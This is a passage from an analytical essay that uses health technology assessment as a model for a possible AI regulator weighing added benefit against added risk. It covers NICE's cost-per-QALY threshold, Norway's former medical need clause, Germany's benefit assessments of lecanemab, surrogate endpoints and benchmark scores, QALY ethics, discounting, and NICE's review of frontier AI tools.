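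Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that spending an extra £1 billion a year on new medicines would lead to about 4,500 deaths and the loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs a year. That implies a cost of about £8,300 per QALY. If the cost were £15,000 per QALY, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs. The £1 billion would gain about 33,000 QALYs if it paid for additional drugs at £30,000 per QALY, but none if it only raised the price of drugs the NHS would have bought anyway. Much of the money may go on higher prices, since NICE already recommends about 70 medicines a year and expects to recommend only a few more.

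Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimated that the whole deal would cost the English NHS £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to 229,000 extra deaths, more than England's excess deaths in the first two years of the covid-19 pandemic. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported that the government disputes such calculations and that the ABPI calls York's research "fundamentally flawed".

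*Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* rightly objects that the estimate includes the health lost elsewhere but not the health the new medicines will bring. The reply also applies the same method to the recent pay rises of England's resident doctors and gets 110,000 to 130,000 deaths. This comparison is meant to make the method look absurd, but a pay rise from a fixed budget does leave less money for other care. It is a better argument for examining all large NHS spending this way than for exempting medicines. Much of what the NHS already does has never been formally appraised.

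Some of the less alarming estimates also imply that the new range is too high. The ABPI's own adjustment for inflation puts the cost of a QALY elsewhere in the NHS at £19,085, and a rough update by Wilson puts it at £22,300. Both are below £25,000, so funding a drug at the bottom of the new range would reduce the nation's health overall. Only higher estimates, like those of Zamora and Towse, could support the increase.

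An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, because after comparing a new model with the alternatives it would still have to decide how much added benefit justifies a given amount of added risk. Economists have had years of death records from 152 areas to help them set NICE's threshold, and they still disagree about whether a QALY costs more or less than £20,000. An AI regulator would have far less evidence. If it required too little benefit, each approval could leave the public worse off even if the regulator had assessed every model correctly. A government that wanted AI companies to invest could also tell the regulator to require less benefit.

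## Norway's rule that a new medicine must be needed

For more than fifty years, Norwegian law allowed companies to sell only medicines that the country needed, and officials could require a new drug to have a better balance of benefit and risk than those already on sale, according to Brooks and Geyer (2016), in *Can a medical need clause help manage the growing costs*. NICE makes a similar comparison, but a company can still sell a drug that NICE turns down. Norway's rule is probably the closest precedent in medicine for a comparative benefit test.

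### How a drug got onto the Norwegian market

Norway began approving manufactured medicines before sale in 1928. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019) traces the history through the archives of the Norwegian health authorities. Legislators were mainly worried about swindlers who used extravagant advertising to sell useless remedies. A company had to show that its product was "medically justified", properly advertised and priced in proportion to its value. Safety was not among the listed criteria. From 1935, each approval lasted only five years.

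In 1938 parliament added the requirement that a medicine be needed, with hardly any debate, and the rule took effect in 1941. Officials could refuse a drug that worked if drugs already on sale did the same job. A new drug could pass if it treated patients better or, normally, if it was cheaper than an identical one. The authorities usually approved several brands of the same drug to prevent monopolies and keep supplies secure, typically two or three in the early 1950s and five to seven later.

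*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?*, also by Brooks and Geyer, describes the procedure. If a company applied in 1980 to sell a new sleeping pill, a committee first asked whether Norway had any medical need for it. If not, the review ended, which left more time for important drugs. Otherwise the committee went on to quality, safety and efficacy, and it wanted data that compared the pill with existing ones. Officials negotiated a price only after approving the drug, though the expected cost often influenced the approval. The state wholesaler, which had a monopoly, then stocked the pill. Five years later the company had to show again that the pill was good enough and still needed, or it would lose the licence or get a conditional one.

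A doctor who wanted an unapproved drug could apply for a special licence. Officials refused very few applications and granted 16,000 in 1977, when Norway had about four million people. The drugs accounted for 2.4% of national spending on medicines that year, but the share could reach 20% in some large regional hospitals. Norway still has a version of this system. NOMA, the Norwegian medicines agency, requires the doctor to explain why no approved product will do.

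The need clause kept many products out of Norway. The country had about 2,200 on sale, while European countries outside the Nordic region had between 7,000 and 25,000. From 1981 to 1983 the authorities rejected about 40% of applications, and the clause contributed to 60% of those rejections, or about a quarter of all applications (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24).

### Antibiotics and other people's infections

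When a patient overuses an antibiotic, the resistant bacteria that survive can infect other people. A regulator that looks only at the benefits and risks to the patient will miss this harm.

Norwegian officials were discussing drug resistance by 1947. A company had applied to sell penicillin in new forms, such as pastilles, and the health director, Karl Evang, feared that people would take them too freely. The Norwegians knew of no clear evidence of penicillin resistance in patients, but bacteria had already become resistant to the older sulfa drugs. Because of these concerns, officials at first refused several penicillin products. They later reluctantly approved the disputed forms, on condition that each prescription could be used only once. They did not object to penicillin itself and allowed 11 brands.

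The rule was much stricter for cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics that companies developed in large numbers in the 1970s. Norway approved three of them between 1965 and 1971 and then refused at least ten more by 1979. These were new substances, so the authorities couldn't dismiss them as copies. They required the company to show that its drug would be the best choice in some situation among all antibiotics on sale, not only among cephalosporins. Older drugs that killed a narrower range of bacteria usually won that comparison.

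Hobæk and Lie report that British and American drug bulletins also called many of the new antibiotics superfluous, but the bulletins could only advise doctors, who could already prescribe the drugs. American regulators removed fixed combinations of antibiotics from the market, but doctors replaced them with cephalosporins and broad-spectrum penicillins, which they used in much the same way.

AI models raise a similar problem, because buyers have little reason to consider harm to other people. Norway shows that a regulator can count such harm when deciding whether to admit a product, even before the evidence is conclusive. But antibiotic resistance builds up over many prescriptions, so officials can watch it grow and tighten the rules, whereas the worst harm from an AI model might come from one person using it once.

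The test for cephalosporins would also be easier for a general-purpose model to pass than for an antibiotic. An antibiotic treats a limited number of infections, so an expert committee can find that an older drug is better for each one. A new AI model has thousands of uses and will almost certainly be the best choice for at least one of them. A regulator that copied the Norwegian test would have to ask whether that advantage was large enough to justify the added risk.

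### What happened when the rule ended

In 1992 Norway signed the agreement on the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to some neighbouring countries. European law barred regulators from refusing a drug on the grounds that the country didn't need it, so Norway's clause ended in January 1994. The state wholesaler also lost its monopoly. The health directorate had argued hard for keeping the clause, but some people whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed believed that the government gave it up to protect the state monopoly on alcohol sales, which it valued more. Britain later raised NICE's threshold, also as part of a trade deal.

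Brooks and Geyer found that the number of drugs in Norway grew steadily after the need clause was repealed, without the sudden expansion that would be expected if the clause had been holding back many useless drugs. In *Norway's National Drug Policy*, Andrew, Jøldal and Tomson had praised the clause for protecting people from useless or unnecessary drugs, and they expected the number of products to rise from 2,200 to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few years. Drug prices fell between 1994 and 2004, and Norway's spending on medicines stayed low by international standards. Consumption kept rising, as it had under the clause. The main change Brooks and Geyer found was that Norway approved more drugs that closely resembled existing ones.

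Approval figures from the medicines agency, which Furu (2001), in *Drug utilisation in a public health perspective*, reproduces, suggest a bigger effect. Norway approved an average of 118 new drugs a year from 1990 to 1995 and about 235 a year from 1996 to 2000. The number of new substances also doubled, from 19 a year to 41. However, the yearly figures show that most of the increase came well after the repeal:

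| | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs approved | 121 | 128 | 141 | 172 | 253 |
| New substances | 16 | 30 | 15 | 31 | 46 |

Companies may have needed time to prepare applications they would never have sent to the old committee. But Furu also notes that regulators in Europe and the United States were speeding up their reviews, which would have brought more drugs to Norway anyway. The figures for 1993 are also hard to interpret, because companies held applications back once they knew the clause was about to end.

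The fall in prices is also poor evidence that the clause had been useless. Norway changed its rules on drug prices, imports and wholesalers at around the same time, and any of these changes could have hidden an effect of the repeal. People who had worked in the system also told Brooks and Geyer that officials moved from controlling drugs through licensing to controlling them through hospitals' lists of approved drugs and decisions about public funding. But *Blue Prescriptions*, a study of Norway's reimbursement scheme, found that in the 1990s officials assessed drugs for public funding largely informally, which left the officials open to lobbying by companies and experts.

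This part of Norway's experience is a poor guide to AI. Norway could drop the need clause without losing control of drug spending because the state still paid for many of the drugs. Most customers of AI companies spend their own money, so a government that stopped controlling release could not rely on a public payer instead.

The evidence on antibiotics is also ambiguous. Norway has historically had less antibiotic resistance than most countries, and its use of antimicrobial drugs continued to fall between 2000 and 2010, long after the repeal. Hobæk and Lie think the clause shaped doctors' habits, which outlasted it. That is plausible, since Norwegian doctors had never become used to many of the drugs popular elsewhere. But the figures would look the same if the clause had made little difference and doctors were cautious for other reasons, such as the independent advice on drugs that the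 state wholesaler's profits helped to fund.

Other Nordic countries also reduced the number of drugs on sale. In *Number and type of psychotropic drugs on the Scandinavian market in 1950-1977*, Hemminki, Pesonen and Hansen counted drugs that act on the mind in four countries and found the fewest in Norway. After the mid-1960s, though, the number fell quickly in Finland and Sweden and stayed fairly constant in Norway. Norway's small market probably also helped keep its number low, because international companies never gave it high priority and may not have applied to sell every drug there.

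### Whether patients were better off

Bjørn Jøldal, who ran the health directorate's pharmaceutical division from 1964 to 1991, concluded that Norway had considerably restricted the number of drugs without harming patients. Defenders of the clause point out that Norway never allowed benoxaprofen or ticrynafen onto the market, two drugs that harmed people in other countries before being withdrawn. These are real successes, but a committee that rejects 40% of applications will keep out some dangerous drugs by luck.

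Nobody seems to have added up the health that patients gained and lost under Norway's rule, as Naci and colleagues did for NICE. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who ran the system or worked closely with it. At least eight of the experts whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed had worked for or with the medicines agency. These people know the most about the clause, but they are also likely to think well of it.

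*The regulatory control of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory agents* (Dukes and Lunde, 1981) provides a more independent check for one group of drugs, painkillers that doctors use for arthritis. Over four years, the Netherlands approved nine of 18 applications. Norway received 15 and approved none, though five were still pending. That left seven such drugs on sale in Norway and 22 in the Netherlands. Dukes and Lunde estimated from what rheumatologists in the two countries prescribed that a reasonable choice required some 10 to 15, so by that estimate Norway had too few and the Netherlands had more than it needed.

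Several evaluations found that the need clause helped Norway deal with important drugs faster, contrary to what opponents of approval would expect. This was because the committee could turn away unneeded drugs without a full review, though drugs of less value took longer. An AI regulator could try the same approach by asking each developer, before any long safety tests, what its model would let people do that they cannot do now. How much time this saved would depend on how quickly the regulator could check the answer. The Norwegian committee could often tell immediately that a drug was unneeded, for example because it was the sixth brand of a familiar sedative.

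### A word that nobody defined

Norwegian law never defined "need", and officials deliberately kept a definition out of the guidelines too, because it would have limited what they could do. Leaving the term undefined let them apply the clause to antibiotic resistance without asking parliament for a new law. They also used the clause to bargain, once telling a company that Norway did not need its broad-spectrum penicillin but that they would reconsider if the price came down.

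Companies could complain, and officials sometimes changed their minds, but there was no appeal on the substance of a decision. When critics objected to this in 1964, Evang replied that the board already contained the country's best medical experts, so it would often be impossible to find better ones to overrule them. The board made its decisions in private, and from 1965 it refused to let its members meet company representatives in person. One of Brooks and Geyer's interviewees called the system a "dictatorship".

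Secrecy may have protected the board from pressure. After the clause ended, the medicines agency rejected ipilimumab, a drug for melanoma, and then allowed it when patient groups campaigned. But secrecy also kept outsiders from knowing whether the board had refused a drug because of resistance, its price or a dislike of the company. The US government's classified threshold for frontier models has the same weakness, and AI developers have far more at stake in the American market than drug companies had in Norway.

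Norwegians tolerated the board's power partly because it left few of them worse off. The domestic drug industry was small. Doctors had influence in the health directorate and could get an unapproved drug through a special licence. Andrew and colleagues also think it helped that Norway built up its policy gradually. By contrast, a comparative benefit test for AI would be introduced in a market that already has large companies and millions of users.

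### Relying on other countries

Special licences worked because companies were already making the drugs for patients in other countries. Brooks and Geyer acknowledge that the heavy use of these licences could mean Norway was "free-riding" on neighbours with looser rules. Norwegian officials could wait while doctors in Britain or Germany learned which new drugs were any good, and those doctors' patients bore the risk.

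A small country could treat AI models the same way. It could refuse to admit a new model, let a few hospitals or security teams use it under permit, and learn from what happened elsewhere. The United States could not do this so easily. If it kept an American developer's model from everyone, the model might not be in use in any other country, leaving the regulator nothing to learn from.

The effect on research would also depend on the size of the market. Drug companies argued that rules like Norway's were incompatible with a research-based industry, while supporters thought they would push companies towards real advances. Norway was too small a market to settle the argument, since a company that lost its Norwegian sales had little reason to change its plans. Dukes and Lunde did warn that the trend in approvals could discourage further research on arthritis drugs unless companies found ones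 with distinct advantages. A rule that covered the American or European market for AI would have a much stronger effect on research, whether it encouraged or discouraged it.

Norway's five-year licences would be easier to copy. One of Brooks and Geyer's interviewees considered them the most important part of the system, because old drugs now stay on sale after better ones appear. AI models go out of date much faster than medicines, so their licences would have to be shorter, perhaps a year. A developer that runs a model on its own computers could switch it off when the licence expired, but downloaded copies would stay in use.

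Norway also had the advantage of a state wholesaler, which handled every approved medicine on its way to a pharmacy or hospital, so an unapproved drug had no ordinary route to patients. Officials could see from the wholesaler's records how much of each drug the country was using, but not who was taking it. The companies that run AI models for customers could supply similar records, but no single organisation handles every model.

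Norway could also benefit from restricting antibiotics even if other countries did not. Resistant bacteria cross borders, but a country whose doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics can still expect less resistance at home. A country that refused a dangerous AI model would get much less protection, because someone abroad could still use the model to design a virus or attack the country's hospitals.

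## Disputes over comparators, missing evidence and the value of health

Unlike Norway's old licensing board, Germany publishes its assessments, including trial data that companies had withheld, so critics can see which parts of the method they disagree with.

### What "not proven" means in Germany

Most new drugs assessed in Germany have not been shown to improve on existing treatment. Wieseler, McGauran and Kaiser (2019), in *New drugs*, reviewed 216 assessments carried out between 2011 and 2017 by IQWiG, where all three work. IQWiG found no proof of added benefit in 125 (58%) and a major or considerable benefit in 54. Mezher (2019), in *German Study Finds Most New Drugs Fail to Improve*, adds that only one of 18 drugs in psychiatry and neurology had a proven advantage, and four of 24 for diabetes.

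IQWiG lacked the evidence to tell whether 106 of the 125 drugs had an advantage. "This doesn't mean we are sure there's no added benefit," Wieseler said in Scientific American's *Are Pricey New Drugs Better Than Old Ones?*. No study had compared 64 of these drugs with standard care, and studies of the other 42 had used an unsuitable comparator, such as a treatment not approved for the patients in question. Only the remaining 19 drugs had gone through a suitable comparison without showing an advantage.

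German strictness is probably not the only reason so many new medicines are judged to have no added benefit. *Provenance and Clinical Benefit of Medicines Introduced to the French Market* reports that more than two-thirds of 632 medicines that went on sale in France between 2008 and 2018 brought no added benefit. But the grades do depend on who awards them. According to the corrected figures for *New drugs* (2019), IQWiG found a major benefit in 21 of its assessments, while the G-BA, which makes the final decision after hearing comments, found one.

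IQWiG wants companies to have compared a drug with standard treatment by the time it reaches the market. Its *Early benefit assessment reveals weaknesses in the development of new drugs* (2019) points out that companies rarely carry out and publish studies after approval, and that these studies rarely confirm an added benefit. Ken Moch, who runs a biotech company, told Scientific American that having to prove superiority can discourage companies from trying to develop alternatives. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis piece on added benefit of new drugs*, drug safety researcher Stephen Evans said that larger trials before marketing were the obvious solution but would make drugs more expensive and delay their release. He did not say whether the trials would be worthwhile despite these drawbacks.

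In *FIFTEEN YEARS OF GERMAN HTA (AMNOG)*, Tomeczkowski, Müller and colleagues analysed all German assessments from July 2011 to July 2026 and found that the share of "no added benefit" verdicts rose from about 53% in the years to 2019 to 64% from 2020 onwards. Such verdicts made up 66% of assessments against an active treatment, but 39% of those where the comparator was supportive care or watchful waiting. Four of the eight authors work for drug companies and another works for the industry's German association.

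They argue that most of these verdicts reflect evidence that companies could not produce or that the G-BA would not accept. Their best support comes from cases in which the comparator was whatever treatment suited each patient, which is hard to reproduce in a trial. The G-BA had accepted the evidence and found the effect insufficient in only 14% of those cases, compared with 36% of cases in which a company could pick one comparator from a list. That fits IQWiG's own earlier count. However, the figures don't show how often a company was unable to run the right trial and how often it preferred not to. Some of the gap between 66% and 39% would also remain even with perfect evidence, because it is harder to improve on a treatment that works than on watchful waiting.

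### One Alzheimer's drug, three questions

Lecanemab, a drug meant to slow early Alzheimer's disease, failed Germany's benefit assessment partly because of its results and partly because a trial was missing. In its main study, 1,795 patients took lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months, and those on lecanemab declined more slowly. But European regulators were worried about serious side effects and licensed it only for people with at most one copy of the ApoE ε4 gene variant. The G-BA therefore left out trial patients not covered by the licence, and compared the drug with what German guidelines recommend at each stage of the disease.

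| Who would take it | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People with mild cognitive impairment | Supportive care | 497 trial patients; no significant difference in symptoms or quality of life |
| People with mild dementia, alongside an older drug | The older drug alone | 277 trial patients; no significant difference in how many got markedly worse |
| People with mild dementia, in place of an older drug | The older drug | No study |

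IQWiG's *[A26-01] Lecanemab (early Alzheimer’s disease)* (2026) records the official verdict in all three rows as "added benefit not proven". In the second row, average symptom scores favoured lecanemab. G-BA (2026) accepted that this difference was statistically significant, but could not rule out that it was too small to matter to patients.

heise online's *Lecanemab* reports that two German neurologists, Jörg Schulz and Lutz Fröhlich, considered the subgroups too small. They also objected to counting only patients who had worsened by at least 15% of the scale, because the disease progresses gradually. If patients vary equally in both groups, the margin of error for an estimate from 277 people is about two and a half times as wide as for one from 1,795, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. A modest benefit can therefore easily go undetected in the smaller group.

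IQWiG's *Lecanemab for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* (2025) attributes the good overall result mainly to trial patients who were not receiving standard German treatment. If so, enrolling more such patients would reveal little about the drug's benefit to patients in Germany. The company could hardly have foreseen the restricted licence, but it could have tested lecanemab against the older drugs, which doctors were already using.

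The G-BA reached a similar verdict on a rival drug, donanemab, in April 2026. In *Neue Medikamente zur Alzheimer-Therapie* (2026), the Deutsche Alzheimer Gesellschaft expressed dismay that two drugs with a European licence had received such verdicts. Schulz had warned that the manufacturer might withdraw lecanemab if price talks broke down, leaving it only to patients who could pay for it themselves. APOTHEKE ADHOC's *Alzheimer* reported in November that German doctors were still using the drug a year after its launch. According to Eisai (2026), the manufacturer, the Canadian drug agency's draft advice in February was against public funding, but its final advice in September was in favour.

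A comparative benefit test would keep an AI model off the market if it had lost a fair comparison or lacked an acceptable one, so the rules on acceptable evidence would decide many cases.

### Tumour scans, biomarkers and benchmark scores

Surrogate outcomes, such as tumour shrinkage, stand in for how patients feel, what they can do and how long they live. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* explains that they make trials smaller, cheaper and shorter. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement* defends their use because waiting years for the final outcome in a deadly disease may put patients at unnecessary risk. In focus groups for *Surrogate endpoints in cost-effectiveness analysis for use in health technology assessment*, people from HTA agencies estimated that at least half of assessments now involve a surrogate outcome.

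A surrogate can predict the outcome well in untreated patients and still mislead about a treatment's effect. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed those beats to save lives. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) recounts that flecainide and encainide suppressed the beats, but more patients died. The drugs could also disturb the heart's rhythm in more dangerous ways, which a count of minor irregular beats did not capture.

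Cancer trials often count a tumour as responding once it has shrunk by 30% on a scan. Patients would not notice the difference between 29% and 31%, and a smaller tumour does not lengthen life if the cancer soon grows back or the drug does enough harm elsewhere. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogate measures, in which only 14% were later shown to extend life. The other 86% may still have done so. Justin Stebbing, a cancer specialist at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that patients in the comparison group may take the new drug later, which can hide its effect on survival, and that shrinking a tumour can also relieve symptoms.

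To validate a surrogate, researchers need a set of trials that measured both it and the final outcome. They check whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also helped patients most. IQWiG expresses the result as a correlation, with 1 being a perfect match. It accepts the surrogate if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and rejects it if the upper end is no more than 0.70. Otherwise, the surrogate's value is uncertain. Lecanemab's manufacturer also submitted measurements of amyloid and tau, the proteins that build up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The G-BA set them aside because the company had not shown that changes in them predict anything a patient would notice. The rule is sensible, but it puts the first drug of a new kind at a disadvantage, because the trials needed to validate its surrogate may not exist yet.

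A benchmark score is a surrogate too. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same check to AI products. Suppose a company changes the model behind its customer support and the test score goes up. The company may know that the automated marker agrees with human judges about individual answers, but it also needs to know whether changes that raise the score tend to solve more customers' problems. Across 183 changes in a public archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy, the scores predicted the real results so poorly that every change needed a live test under Schultzberg's rule.

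Schultzberg also finds that poor measurements can make a good surrogate look bad. In a worked example, test results explain 60% of the variation in real effects, but noise in both measurements reduces the apparent figure to 24%. A company that relies on scores alone also stops collecting the live results that would show when the scores no longer work. Schultzberg proposes sending some randomly chosen changes to a live test even when their scores look good enough.

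A model can score well on a test without helping the people who use it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a trial in which language models identified 95% of conditions from complete descriptions by doctors. The score fell to 83% when patients wrote the descriptions and to 64% when the information came out over a conversation. When members of the public used the models and made the final decision themselves, they were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. Today's models would probably do better at every stage than the older ones tested. But about half the drop from 95% to 34% came from what people did with the answers, which no benchmark that tests a model alone can measure. An AI regulator could therefore use benchmark scores as evidence of benefit only after checking that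 higher scores lead to better outcomes for people in real use.

### Whose health counts, and how much

Once assessors know what a drug does for patients, they still have to value those effects. The most common moral objection to the QALY is that it undervalues disabled people. *Single-payer Systems Rely on Reductive Criteria for Care Decisions*, from the American Action Forum, a US think tank hostile to HTA, repeats this objection from patient groups. Suppose a drug cures a fatal infection and gives two people ten more years each. One is otherwise fully healthy and gains 10 QALYs. The other uses a wheelchair, is in a health state that the public values at 0.7, and gains 7. At £25,000 per QALY, a health service that judged patients one at a time would pay up to £250,000 to save the first person and £175,000 to save the second.

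Defenders of the QALY reply that NICE makes one decision for everybody with the infection rather than judging patients one at a time, so both people get the drug. This is a good answer for the infection but a weaker one for a drug that prolongs life in a muscle-wasting disease without restoring strength, because the extra years of every patient with that disease count for less.

They can also point out that the quality scale often works in disabled people's favour. Raising someone's score from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 2 QALYs even if they live no longer, whereas a measure of survival alone would show no benefit. One compromise is to value every added year equally, whatever the patient's disability. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American appraisal body, reports such a figure alongside the QALY. However, this method gives ten extra years in severe pain the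 same value as ten in good health.

A related dispute is over whose ratings of health to use. NICE uses the public's, on the grounds that the public pays. People who have adapted to a disability often rate their own health higher than others would. Using their ratings would increase the estimated value of prolonging their lives but reduce the estimated value of curing the disability.

*NICE Methods Changes* (Dawoud, Raad and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE plans to adopt a new set of values for states of health after a consultation. The values are based on interviews with 1,200 members of the public. The new questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, offers five levels of difficulty instead of three for each of five aspects of health, such as pain and mobility, so it can distinguish 3,125 states of health, up from 243. A drug's ICER may change as a result, even though nothing has changed for the patients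 who take it.

**Severity weights** address the complaint that a QALY counts the same however ill the recipient is. NICE compares the QALYs patients can expect on current treatment with those expected for people of the same age and sex without the disease. If patients stand to lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of the QALYs they would have without the disease, NICE multiplies the drug's QALY gains by 1.2. At 18 QALYs or 95%, it multiplies them by 1.7. The absolute threshold mostly helps young patients, who have more years to lose, and the percentage threshold helps old people who are close to death.

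The cut-offs also cause disputes. In 2024 NICE rejected Enhertu for a type of advanced breast cancer after placing the disease in the middle category. The American Action Forum objects that the drug held the cancer back for an average of five extra months. A higher multiplier might have changed the decision, but it would not have reduced the loss to patients whose care would have been cut to fund the drug.

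Families also bear some of the burden of illness. NICE rejected lecanemab in June 2025, and the manufacturer appealed. The manufacturer's spokesperson says the appeal panel concluded that NICE had "grossly under-estimated" the effect on carers, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE opens consultation on previously-rejected Alzheimer’s treatments donanemab and lecanemab*. In July 2026, NICE's committee again considered carers' quality of life and the cost of giving the infusions, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026).

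American law restricts the use of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers, and the 2022 law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices forbids it to value extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people less than extending the lives of others. American insurers still have to weigh one patient's gain against another's without QALYs, and they don't have to publish how they do it. They often make patients try a cheaper drug first if the insurer thinks the new one is no better.

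A regulator that measured the benefits of AI models on a single scale would face the same objection from anyone whose gains it gave less weight.

### Benefits many years away

Appraisers usually count a benefit for less the later it comes, which economists call discounting. NICE's standard rate is 3.5% a year, for both health and costs, and it allows 1.5% in a few cases, mainly for treatments that restore very ill people to nearly full health for a long time. The value today of a QALY that arrives in *t* years, at a rate of *r*, is

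value today = 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

| Years until the benefit | Value at 3.5% | Value at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

A treatment that costs £15,000 now and gains one QALY in 20 years has an ICER of £15,000 without discounting. Discounting the QALY at 1.5% a year raises the ICER to about £20,200. At 3.5% it is about £29,800, well inside the range where NICE examines treatments more closely.

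Analysts discount future costs because a pound that the NHS does not need until 2046 can earn a return in the meantime. If they did not discount future health as well, almost any programme would look better postponed, since its costs would shrink while its benefits stayed the same. Another reason to discount health is that people tend to want good things sooner and may not live to enjoy later ones. The argument against is that a year without pain in 2046 will be worth as much to the person living it as a year without pain is now. Discounting makes vaccines, treatments for children and one-off gene therapies look less worthwhile, because their costs come at once and their benefits take decades.

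Analysts must predict a distant benefit before they can discount it. Lecanemab's main trial lasted 18 months, but Alzheimer's disease can last many years. In a hypothetical example, patients on a drug are five months behind other patients in their decline after 18 months. If the drug keeps working at the same rate, they will be 20 months behind after six years. If it stops working but they keep what they have gained, they will still be five months behind, and if the effect wears off, they will have gained nothing lasting. All three forecasts fit the trial results equally well. When NICE turned down both Alzheimer's drugs, its committee cited the lack of long-term evidence as well as the small benefits in the trials.

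Companies often follow patients after a trial ends, but by then everyone is usually taking the drug, so there is no untreated group to compare them with. Patients who are doing badly are also more likely to drop out, so those who remain look healthier than the full group would.

Most AI models go out of date too soon for the discount rate to change the estimated value of their ordinary benefits much, but the rate would greatly affect how much weight a regulator gave to any harm that lasted for generations.

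### Which disputes data could settle

A trial comparing lecanemab with the older dementia drugs would show whether it works better than they do, a question its manufacturer left open. Longer trials would show whether the benefit lasts, and enough of them would show whether clearing amyloid from the brain helps patients. Better data could narrow the dispute over what a QALY costs elsewhere in the NHS. These disagreements are about facts, so evidence could help resolve them, though the studies would be slow and expensive.

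No trial can show whether a year of life should count equally for a disabled person, whether benefits to the sickest people should count for more, or how much less a later benefit should count. Surveys can measure public opinion on these questions, but a majority can be unfair to a minority, and somebody still has to decide whether to follow the majority's view.

Some disputes involve both evidence and judgement. Researchers can ask patients how much decline they notice, which would help to test the G-BA's 15% rule, but how much slowing is worth paying for is a matter of judgement. Respondents to the G-BA's consultation pointed out that some people with mild dementia do not take the older drugs, because of side effects or other medical reasons. The G-BA still chose the older drugs as the comparator because the guideline strongly recommends them. Researchers can count the patients who do not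 take them, but a bigger trial would not have settled whether the comparator should be recommended care or the care patients actually get.

Lawmakers also choose where to place the burden of proof. Germany leaves unproven drugs on sale, so missing evidence mainly hurts the manufacturer, which receives a lower price. Banning those drugs would also hurt patients, including those whom the drugs might have helped.

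## Whether to appraise the model or its uses

The G-BA made three separate comparisons for lecanemab because patients at different stages of Alzheimer's disease had different alternatives. A general-purpose AI model would need many more. A hospital may use it to draft letters, a bank to look for fraud and a student to learn French, and each has a different alternative. An assessor could judge the model once, before release, or judge each use separately, as NICE does when a medicine treats several diseases.

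### The case for judging each use

A technology's benefit is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. To measure a model's benefit, an assessor has to know who is using it, what for, and what they would otherwise do. Whatever its abilities, a model has no benefits until someone uses it. It may be better than the alternatives for a hospital and worse for a bank, and an average of the two results wouldn't help either decide whether to use it.

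A comparison can work well when the task is clear, as it is for driverless cars. Waymo runs driverless taxis in American cities, and the obvious comparator is a human driver. Waymo's own published analyses have found that its cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If human drivers would have had 100 such crashes over some distance and the driverless cars had 40, for example, the added benefit would be 60 crashes avoided.

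Driving suits this kind of comparison because miles and injuries are easy to count, the harm is immediate, and there are plenty of human crashes to compare with. The result still depends partly on which human drivers Waymo treats as comparable, and it is less informative about deaths because they are much rarer than injuries.

A good result applies only to the kind of driving it came from. Self-driving cars that do well on city streets might still handle freeway roadworks badly. One advantage of judging uses separately is that a state could then bar the cars from freeways while still letting them carry passengers in the city.

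But Waymo could collect this evidence only because its cars were already on the road, so a regulator that demanded it before allowing the first ride would never have got it.

### What NICE's advisers found

NICE has mostly appraised AI tools with fixed algorithms, such as software that helps to read scans. It expects more flexible tools soon, so it asked its Decision Support Unit, an academic group in Sheffield, to look into them. The unit's page announcing the project, *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies (‘Frontier AI’)*, describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models.

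The finished report, *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), instead defines frontier AI as technology whose effects, costs and risks depend on how an organisation sets it up and runs it, and which can change in important ways after deployment. The size of the underlying model doesn't matter. NICE had asked about models, but its advisers concluded that an appraisal has to examine a tool in use.

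Their main example is an assistant built into a hospital's electronic patient records. One hospital might let it draft notes that a doctor has to edit and sign. Another might let the same assistant fill in parts of the record, suggest follow-up and start further steps unless somebody intervenes. In the second hospital, a mistake can affect a patient's care before a doctor notices it.

**The tool keeps changing.** The supplier can replace the underlying model, and either the supplier or the hospital can change the documents the assistant uses, its standing instructions, its safety filters or its place in the doctor's routine. Any of these changes can alter what the assistant does, even if its name and version number stay the same. Hill and colleagues think this is the main way frontier AI differs from what NICE already appraises.

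As a result, evidence about the assistant goes out of date quickly. If a study takes a year and the supplier updates the assistant every month, the results describe a version that is 12 updates old. Evidence about medicines also goes out of date, as better treatments arrive and doctors change their habits, but the medicine itself stays the same.

Hill and colleagues therefore want NICE to review its guidance when a tool has probably changed, as well as on fixed dates. NICE's guidance often used to give a review date, but NICE carried out relatively few of these reviews.

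Nobody knows which changes to a tool should require a new review. If every small update requires one, suppliers have a reason to make changes without reporting them, but if only major new versions require one, changes that affect patients will go unexamined. NICE may also be unable to tell whether a tool's performance has changed without a lot of work on the data, so even deciding whether to hold a review can be expensive.

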